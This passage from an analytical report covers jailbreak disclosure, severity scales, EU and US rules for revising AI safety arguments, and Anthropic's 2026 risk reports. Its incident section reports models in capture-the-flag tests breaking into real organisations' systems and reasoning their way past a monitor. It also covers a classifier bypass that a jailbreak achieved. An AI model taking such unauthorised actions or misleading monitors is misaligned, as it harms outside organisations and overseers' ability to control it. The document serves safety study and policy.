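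When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", as the BBC reported and ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* repeated. These statements explain why officials wanted a faster response, but they don't identify anything an attacker could do with the bypass that other models wouldn't also allow. Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the concern either, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

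Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. On 12 June it described a small number of minor, previously known weaknesses, but it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. The code turned out to be easy for other models to produce, but on the first day outsiders had no good way to judge either side's claims.

#### A failed safeguard or a new capability?

The bypass showed that a safeguard had failed, because Fable 5 did something its classifiers should have blocked. It did not reveal a new capability, because Anthropic already knew the underlying model was very good at this kind of work and had given Mythos 5 to defenders for that reason.

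A deployer that discovers a new capability needs to retest its claims about what the model can do, but if a safeguard has failed, it needs to find out what else the same failure could allow. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique was, because the technique might also have worked on software whose weaknesses only the strongest models can find. Anthropic said the technique had reached only low-risk behaviour, but it reported no tests on such software in its post. Officials who lacked those test results had some reason to be cautious for a few days.

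Even so, a ban on foreign nationals was a poor response. The doubt was about whether the safeguards block dangerous requests, and an American could use the same bypass. Sending a much wider range of requests about software weaknesses to Opus 4.8 during the investigation would have addressed that doubt more directly. Many programmers would have gotten worse answers, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

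The suspension also caused a loss of trust that outlasted it. Andrew Bloster of Black Duck, a software security company, told ITPro that security leaders had become wary of depending on models that might suddenly disappear from the global market. A deployer should include this loss in its estimate of C, even though access itself is easy to restore.

#### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says it will try to reduce these false positives.

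This repair builds on what Anthropic calls a "safety margin". The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a slightly successful jailbreak reaches only those. This is different from a safety margin in the sense of a gap between measured and dangerous capability. Anthropic had already made its margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It believes the reported jailbreaks got into the margin but did not reach the core behaviours it most wanted to block.

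The 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique, and attackers can change their methods. They can also keep retrying the same technique, although Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help them. The company monitors patterns of use, which should make repeated attempts easier to notice.

Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Later in the summer, the research organisation FAR.AI published a comparison of four models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and estimated that developing one, if one exists, would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000. $58 was enough to develop one for Grok 4.5. Fable 5's safeguards therefore look strong compared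 with some competitors', but a government or a large criminal group could easily afford $14,000.

### Rating the severity of a bypass

During the dispute, companies and governments had no common way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The first two cover what an attacker gains, and the other two how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem. The last column of the table shows how the criteria apply to Amazon's finding, based on the public accounts.

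| Criterion | When the score is high | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output greatly speeds up even experts | None, if weaker models can match everything it unlocked |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Probably low, with several weaknesses found but only one exploit shown |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes few tries and little skill with language models | Uncertain, because a demonstration is not a complete attack |
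| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Low if only Amazon knew it, higher if others found it independently |

The last row is uncertain because CNAS says officials also received reports of jailbreaks by several other companies, but doesn't say whether they used the same technique.

An early draft, which SecurityBrief UK covered on 3 July, turns the criteria into a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Reviewers add up the four scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical". Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for instance if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

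A technique with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or widely known it is. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0. If reviewers thought the technique could also reach abilities that weaker models lack, the other three scores would count and the level could be higher. The draft makes the central disagreement easier to see but doesn't resolve it.

The result also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner can detect the flaw. This scoring is sensible for a single flaw that defenders have had years to fix, but it is less reassuring for general skills such as writing exploits, where the comparison can hide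 a rise in total risk, as other marginal-risk arguments can.

CNAS proposes four criteria: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. All but depth overlap with Anthropic's. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also through long agentic tasks. Any common scale should include it, because an agent that stays jailbroken can carry out an attack as well as describe one.

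CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. The government's response would then range from a patch, to wider corrections to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access. Government testing would reduce a conflict of interest, since Anthropic was judging a finding that had led to its newest product being taken off the market.

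These steps work only if researchers report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes Anthropic's new reporting programme for Fable 5 as unusually open. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing and excludes jailbreaks on other subjects, such as biological weapons. Most developers' disclosure programmes exclude jailbreaks entirely. Anthropic has also promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to take preliminary measures immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

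Companies do not appear to have agreed on a common scale for grading jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum was proposing one modelled on CVSS, a widely used scoring system for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble Anthropic's criteria. It is unclear whether any company has used either scale to decide how to respond to a real jailbreak. In August, the White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities, but *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it is not releasing the framework publicly. Deployers therefore can't consult it to learn how officials would judge another bypass.

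## What do laws, codes and company policies require?

The European Union has rules on when a company must revise its safety argument. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address certain risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists these as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. California has a narrower law in force, a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and the leading developers have their own policies. The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline relied on export controls, which do not set out when a safety argument must be revised.

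### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that does not sign must still obey the EU AI Act, but it has to prove its compliance another way.

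*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the code's full text. Zacherl was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter, which applies only to models with "systemic risk". The drafters assumed that the chapter would cover 5 to 15 companies. Three of its measures concern keeping a safety argument current.

#### Stating when the argument would fail

Before release, a signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold (the safety argument's validity conditions).

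The invented company from earlier sections might write that its argument fails if anyone gets the model to complete the simulated network attack, or if malicious attempts exceed 1,000 a year. Anyone could check whether either condition had been met. A condition such as "if capabilities increase significantly" would arguably satisfy the measure too, but would be much less useful. Google DeepMind's case about scheming had a similar weakness, because it covered "immediate successors" without a measurable limit on their capability.

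The justification must include a safety margin, which under Measure 4.1 should allow for capability improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full capabilities, and people getting around the safeguards. The margin therefore covers both gains in capability and the discovery of abilities the model already had.

#### Lighter tests between full assessments

Measure 1.2 requires signatories to keep assessing risk throughout a model's life. This includes "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated and need not meet the Code's full testing standards. The company runs them at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, affordances or inference compute (the computation a model uses when it runs). For example, a company might test every month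 and again whenever it doubles the token budget it offers customers. Depending on the results, it may have to widen the assessment or repeat it in full.

The Code does not specify how often a company should run the lighter tests. These tests could also miss a great deal if the company keeps using its original scaffold.

Measure 3.5 partly makes up for this by requiring monitoring after release. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Except in unusual cases, a company cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These rules make it more likely that someone outside the company will find what its own testers missed.

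#### Updating the report

Measure 7.6 requires an update when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. It gives five examples:

- One of the conditions stated under Measure 7.2 has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
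- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Evaluation methods have improved materially, or something else suggests that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The last example matters most for an unmodified model. The university group's scaffold showed that the company's tests had been too weak, so the company would have to update its report even though it had not changed the model.

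The measure's general rule and three of its five examples use "materially" or a close variant, but the chapter's glossary does not define the term. Each company therefore has to judge how much damage to its argument counts as material. The requirement of reasonable grounds limits this freedom somewhat, because the AI Office can ask what a sensible company would have concluded from the same evidence.

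### Deadlines under the Code

The rules are strictest for changes that a company makes on purpose. Suppose the invented company wants to give its model a web browser. The Code, in Zacherl's copy, sets this order of events:

1. The company carries out a full risk assessment, reusing any earlier work that is still appropriate.
2. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards or restricts access, and then assesses the risk again.
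3. It completes the updated Model Report, with a version number and a log of what changed and why.
4. It releases the browser.

The company must also give the AI Office access to the new report within five business days of getting the internal approvals needed to confirm it. The company may delay by up to 15 business days if it promptly sends an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The Code requires the company to finish its own reasoning before the launch but doesn't require the AI Office's permission, so the company could approve the report and launch the browser on the same day, before officials had read the full document.

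When a discovery prompts the update, the deadline is much looser, and the company should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. The five-day period starts only when the company approves the update, so a slow internal process delays when officials see it.

The Code sets fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. Once a company knows that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. But the Code sets no fixed deadline for reporting that a model has become able to help someone break into a network.

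However, the company cannot carry on as before while it rewrites the report. Under Measure 4.2, it may keep a model on the market only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or it can foresee that they soon won't be, it has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. The invented company expected far more successful attacks than its own limit allowed, so it would have to take action on the service well before it finished the report.

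#### The six-month update

A company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk, under criteria that compare it with a reference model.

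The exception for unchanged models is hard to apply when the weights stay the same. A company that has added no tools may conclude that nothing has changed, but only a new round of elicitation would show whether users can now get more out of the model. On a literal reading, a model has not "changed" when somebody discovers an ability it always had. The company would still have to correct a materially inaccurate assessment, but it might not learn of the inaccuracy unless it tested the model again. Well-chosen trigger points under Measure 1.2 would solve much of this problem.

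Older models can also drop out of the six-month cycle when a more capable one replaces them at the top of the range, even if millions of people still use them, but the general duty to update still applies to them.

#### Who sees the update

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A company must publish a summary only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

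Under the Code's transparency chapter, a developer must keep its model documentation up to date and answer downstream deployers' requests for information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. But a deployer has to ask, and it may not know that an outsider has discovered something worth asking about.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

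The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

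The AI Office has a small staff to exercise these strong powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. A year earlier, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. With so few people, the AI Office will probably depend heavily on what companies tell it. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

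The Code's vaguer terms still have to be clarified through enforcement. For example, companies can only guess how long "a reasonable amount of time" is until the AI Office penalises a late update or publicly accepts one.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in this report.

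The law lets each large developer decide what counts as a substantial modification. The developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides this and which criteria lead it to update the framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These deadlines apply to the framework, which describes the company's general procedures, and don't require a new assessment of a particular model.

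A newly discovered capability in an unmodified model does not by itself require a new transparency report. It is also not normally a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A better scaffold built by an outsider would qualify only if it led to such an event.

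The law could still apply indirectly, because large developers have to follow their own published frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework promises a review whenever outsiders elicit a dangerous ability from its model, skipping that review could break the law. A company that doesn't promise a review doesn't take on this duty, so the law gives companies some reason to promise less.

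A developer's legally binding commitments may be in a different document from its best-known safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the company addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so breaking the policy would not necessarily break the law.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53, so it too requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law has a general rule requiring developers to reassess an unmodified model after a new finding about it.

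### Company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed timetable. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic published one in August 2026, so the next is due by February 2027. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

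Between these reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed. In the second case, it then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

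Neither situation covers a new finding about a model already on sale. Version 3.3 changed the rules on these extra analyses in May, but neither it nor version 3.4 added a requirement for one after such a finding. A Risk Report can also describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If an outsider published a dangerous scaffold just after the date the report describes, Anthropic could leave it out and discuss it in the next report, about seven months after the discovery. Anthropic might well respond sooner, as it did with Fable 5, but this policy would not require it to publish a revised argument.

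The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a new review when the company significantly changes how it deploys an existing model. Examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights or adding major features, if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. The framework also calls for a review when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Most of these events originate with OpenAI, so it would learn of them without outside help.

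The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allowed the company to update a safety case if monitoring after release showed that this was necessary, but did not define what would make an update necessary. Material updates went to an internal governance body. The 2026 version adds periodic assessments for models at its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

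| Rule or policy | What triggers an update | Deadline | Who decides | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A deliberate material change, or grounds to believe the justification is materially undermined | Before the change goes live, or a reasonable time after a discovery | The company, though the Commission can intervene | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| EU Code, most capable models | Six months since the last report, with exceptions | Six months | The company | As above |
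| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | By the time of deployment | The company | A transparency report |
| Anthropic | The calendar, a significantly more capable public model, or a riskier internal one | Three to six months for regular reports, 30 days for the internal model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A report with some redactions |
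| OpenAI (April 2025) | A new frontier model, a significant change in deployment, or an unexpectedly large gain | Before deployment | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | Test results and reasoning for major releases |
| Google DeepMind | Monitoring that shows a need, or a model at a tracked level | Periodic | Internal governance bodies | Reports on some models |

In every row, the company makes the first decision. Anthropic's policy involves others the most. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. The policy requires an outside review in two cases: when the trust asks for one, and when the report both covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information readers would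 need to judge the risk.

The triggers for updating a safety argument are about as vague as the risk thresholds that Stelling and colleagues criticised in December 2025. People can honestly disagree about what counts as "significantly more capable", "materially undermined" or "necessary", and a company that doesn't want to revisit its argument can use that vagueness to delay.

### Flexible wording or fixed triggers?

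Anthropic's record is the best evidence in this dispute because the company started with fixed rules and then loosened them. Its first policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months. The October 2024 version instead required them after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or every six months of accumulated improvements to an already trained model. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this scheme with regular Risk Reports.

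Anthropic gave practical reasons for loosening the rules in 2024. According to its policy's changelog, the three-month interval pushed teams to test often instead of improving their tests, and fixed methods went out of date. The original policy required testers to use a set share of computing power for elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer below each threshold, but the company found that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

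Anthropic (2026) also describes where it fell short of the original rules. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, and says the delay led to better elicitation. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. In one area, the tests were not designed to show whether the sixfold buffer existed.

This record supports a longer interval and more freedom in choosing methods, but it is much weaker evidence against having a deadline at all. Outsiders could learn that Anthropic was three days late only because the deadline was specific, and they could not have done so if the update had been due "within a reasonable time".

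Critics worry about who uses this flexibility. A comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the October 2024 version, complained that "practically nothing is predefined". It said that staff designed the tests as they went along and sent the evidence to a chief executive with a strong incentive to deploy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

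Anthropic replies that if one company paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument about pausing, but it has little bearing on how soon a company should correct a published assessment, since a correction is far less of a burden than a pause.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that company frameworks have served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so vague wording in a framework can become a vague legal duty.

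Much of the disagreement goes away if the trigger and the deadline are fixed but the methods stay open. A company could promise to publish a revised argument within 30 days of confirming that one of its inability claims has been refuted, and still choose the best tests available at the time. Anthropic already accepts a 30-day limit for internal models, so it would be hard to argue that a similar limit for public ones is impractical. The company may have good reasons to withhold some details, since attackers could learn from a quickly published report which scaffold to use. It could send those details to the AI Office in confidence and publish the rest.

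A fixed trigger can discourage a company from looking for problems. If the 30 days begin when the company confirms a finding, staff under pressure may postpone the confirmation or avoid running the test. Starting the period when the company receives a credible report would prevent some of this delay. But many reports turn out to be wrong, so the company would need a quick way to dismiss the wrong ones, with a written reason that a regulator could check.

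## How have published risk assessments been revised, and did reviewers agree?

Anthropic's 2026 assessments are the best-documented series of revisions to a frontier safety argument. They include Risk Reports from February and August, an April update, and system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Outside reviewers examined several of these documents, sometimes with access to unpublished text.

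### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models as "very low". The argument in its report began with expectations based on earlier models and the training process, then turned to an alignment assessment, a set of tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The most capable model the report covered was Claude Opus 4.6.

In April, Anthropic kept its risk rating at "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview but said the risk was higher than for previous models. It also thought it would have to work faster on mitigations to keep risks low. In August, it raised the rating to "low". By then the main models were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily.

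SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company said it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* adds that Anthropic thought its individual claims still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The two accounts are compatible, since the incidents gave Anthropic a reason to trust its own assessment less. Anthropic did not calculate how much they had increased the risk.

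The change from "very low" to "low" doesn't show how the argument for any single model changed. The two reports covered different models, and Anthropic had replaced February's category of "sabotage" with "misalignment in high-stakes settings", so the ratings are not directly comparable.

### Four break-ins during tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It found a fourth case in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

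All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which is normal for such tests.

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.
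- An internal research model broke into unrelated systems and stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company took this as evidence of what they believed. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. The model's behaviour hardly changed when the evidence that its surroundings were real became clearer, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

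Other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, and were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond solving the exercise.

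The August Risk Report came out on 14 August, so it could take account of the three incidents disclosed in July but not of the September analysis. It didn't cover the fourth incident. Anthropic also knew of a separate case that AISI had reported on 4 August, but had not yet reviewed the transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it took unauthorised actions online. The new rating was therefore based on only part of the evidence, and Anthropic had not yet withdrawn its milder explanation.

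The fourth incident also casts doubt on the February rating. It happened in January, the month before Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low", but the company did not notice it for about seven months. The model involved was an early version, not the one on sale. Even so, the assessment relied on experience with the company's models and left out a serious incident involving one of them.

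### What the incidents did to the argument

The August report treats misalignment as a property of what a model computes, whether or not anyone can observe it. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a fully informed, reasonable person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. The report splits the risk into several types of misalignment and, for each type, uses the formula

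risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated

Mowshowitz objects that the formula is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure its terms. That is a fair criticism of using it to calculate risk, but the formula is still useful for revising an argument because it separates evidence about how often a model misbehaves from evidence about whether anyone would stop the misbehavior.

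Anthropic organised the argument into eight claims. In the table, "pervasive" misalignment appears across many kinds of input, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears in conditions so narrow that testers may miss it. The last column shows how the later findings about the four incidents affect the argument.

| Claim in the August report | How the incidents bear on it |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | No model tried to hide its actions, but one model's reasoning would have misled a monitor |
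| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Faults that Anthropic already knew about led to more severe actions than before |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Testing before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | The behaviour appeared in a situation that nobody had tested |
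| 5. Catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | The incidents went unnoticed until Anthropic searched old transcripts |
| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Little direct evidence |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Attacks on ordinary outside companies were not one of the eight listed routes to catastrophe |
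| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | None |

None of the incidents refutes a claim outright, because the claims concern catastrophic harm and the actual harm was far smaller. The incidents are mostly undercutting defeaters, which weaken the inferences behind the claims. The clearest example is the inference from "our tests found no severe misalignment" to "there probably is none", which supports claims 3 and 4. Anthropic had made the same inference in April. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes the company's conclusion that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". That conclusion depends on the assessment's ability to find such propensities. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that it had received no warning about Mythos 5 from its pre-release audits.

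Claim 1, which concerns covert capabilities, matters most because many of the other claims depend on it. Covert capabilities are abilities to get around the oversight a company uses to evaluate and restrain a model. If models lack them, an absence of observed misbehaviour is good evidence that little is happening. The August report acknowledges that several claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and its limitations include the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than expected.

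Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents and found that a new one, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 may not have intended to deceive anyone. But a monitor that depends on a model's own account can fail whether the model is lying or has reached a false conclusion through its reasoning, so claim 1 should cover both.

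This affects claim 5 as well. Anthropic argues there, in part, that a misaligned model would have to try several times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance of detection, monitoring has an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. But if the same faulty reasoning misleads the monitor every time, ten attempts are no more likely to be detected than one.

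Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic failed to notice three break-ins among 141,006 runs until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. This is strong evidence about how well Anthropic monitored its tests, but weaker evidence about claim 5, which mainly concerns its internal use of its models, where it has other monitors. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch the behaviour. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would also have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July.

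Newer models also took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated version of such an exercise, at about 30 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result is uncertain evidence of what they would do to a real target. The original incidents also took 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, so a short test could easily miss the behaviour.

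The August report also disclosed a failure unrelated to the models' behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the use of classifiers meant to stop models helping with biological weapons. A safeguard argument that assumed the classifiers covered all use would have been wrong throughout that period, even if the classifiers worked perfectly. A routine check that each safeguard was switched on for each group of users could have found the gap much earlier than any test of the classifiers' accuracy.

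### Was AI doubling the pace of research?

The disagreement with reviewers was sharpest on another subject, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this. As Cotra summarises the July version, the company crosses it if two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
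- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic revised the threshold as well as the assessment. In April, it clarified that the threshold meant a doubling of progress in capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. If these reports are even roughly right, the company would be far past a threshold based on productivity.

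In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had already objected that the February argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. A company that asks only whether AI can replace its researchers may miss this acceleration. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used.

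In August, Anthropic said in its public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

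METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It disagreed about whether those models had crossed the early warning threshold, which METR considered plausible, and about how Anthropic had described the evidence.

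Anthropic could reasonably report that its best estimate of the acceleration, 1.97, was below the threshold of 2. But METR's criticism of the wording seems right, because nobody could measure the acceleration precisely enough to distinguish the two numbers, and METR's own later estimate had a wide interval. Readers of the public report could not tell that the company's estimate was so close to the threshold. Whether it was above or below also mattered in practice, because crossing the threshold is one of the conditions that make an outside review compulsory.

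Later system cards gave lower figures than the private report had. Mowshowitz notes that the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more, and a later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. A company's published figures can therefore lag behind what its staff know, even if each figure is accurate for the models it includes.

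Anthropic changed its position in early November. It initially warned in the filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

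This let Anthropic accept the threshold without conceding that its August conclusion had been wrong. However, the July policy already covered expected progress, so the August report had to be right about the near future as well as the present. A private estimate just below 2 would have made it hard to rule out a doubling soon. As Cotra summarizes the rule, it does not specify how far ahead Anthropic must look. If it did, reviewers could tell whether Anthropic's expectations had changed between August and November or it had applied the rule differently.

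#### What the redactions hid

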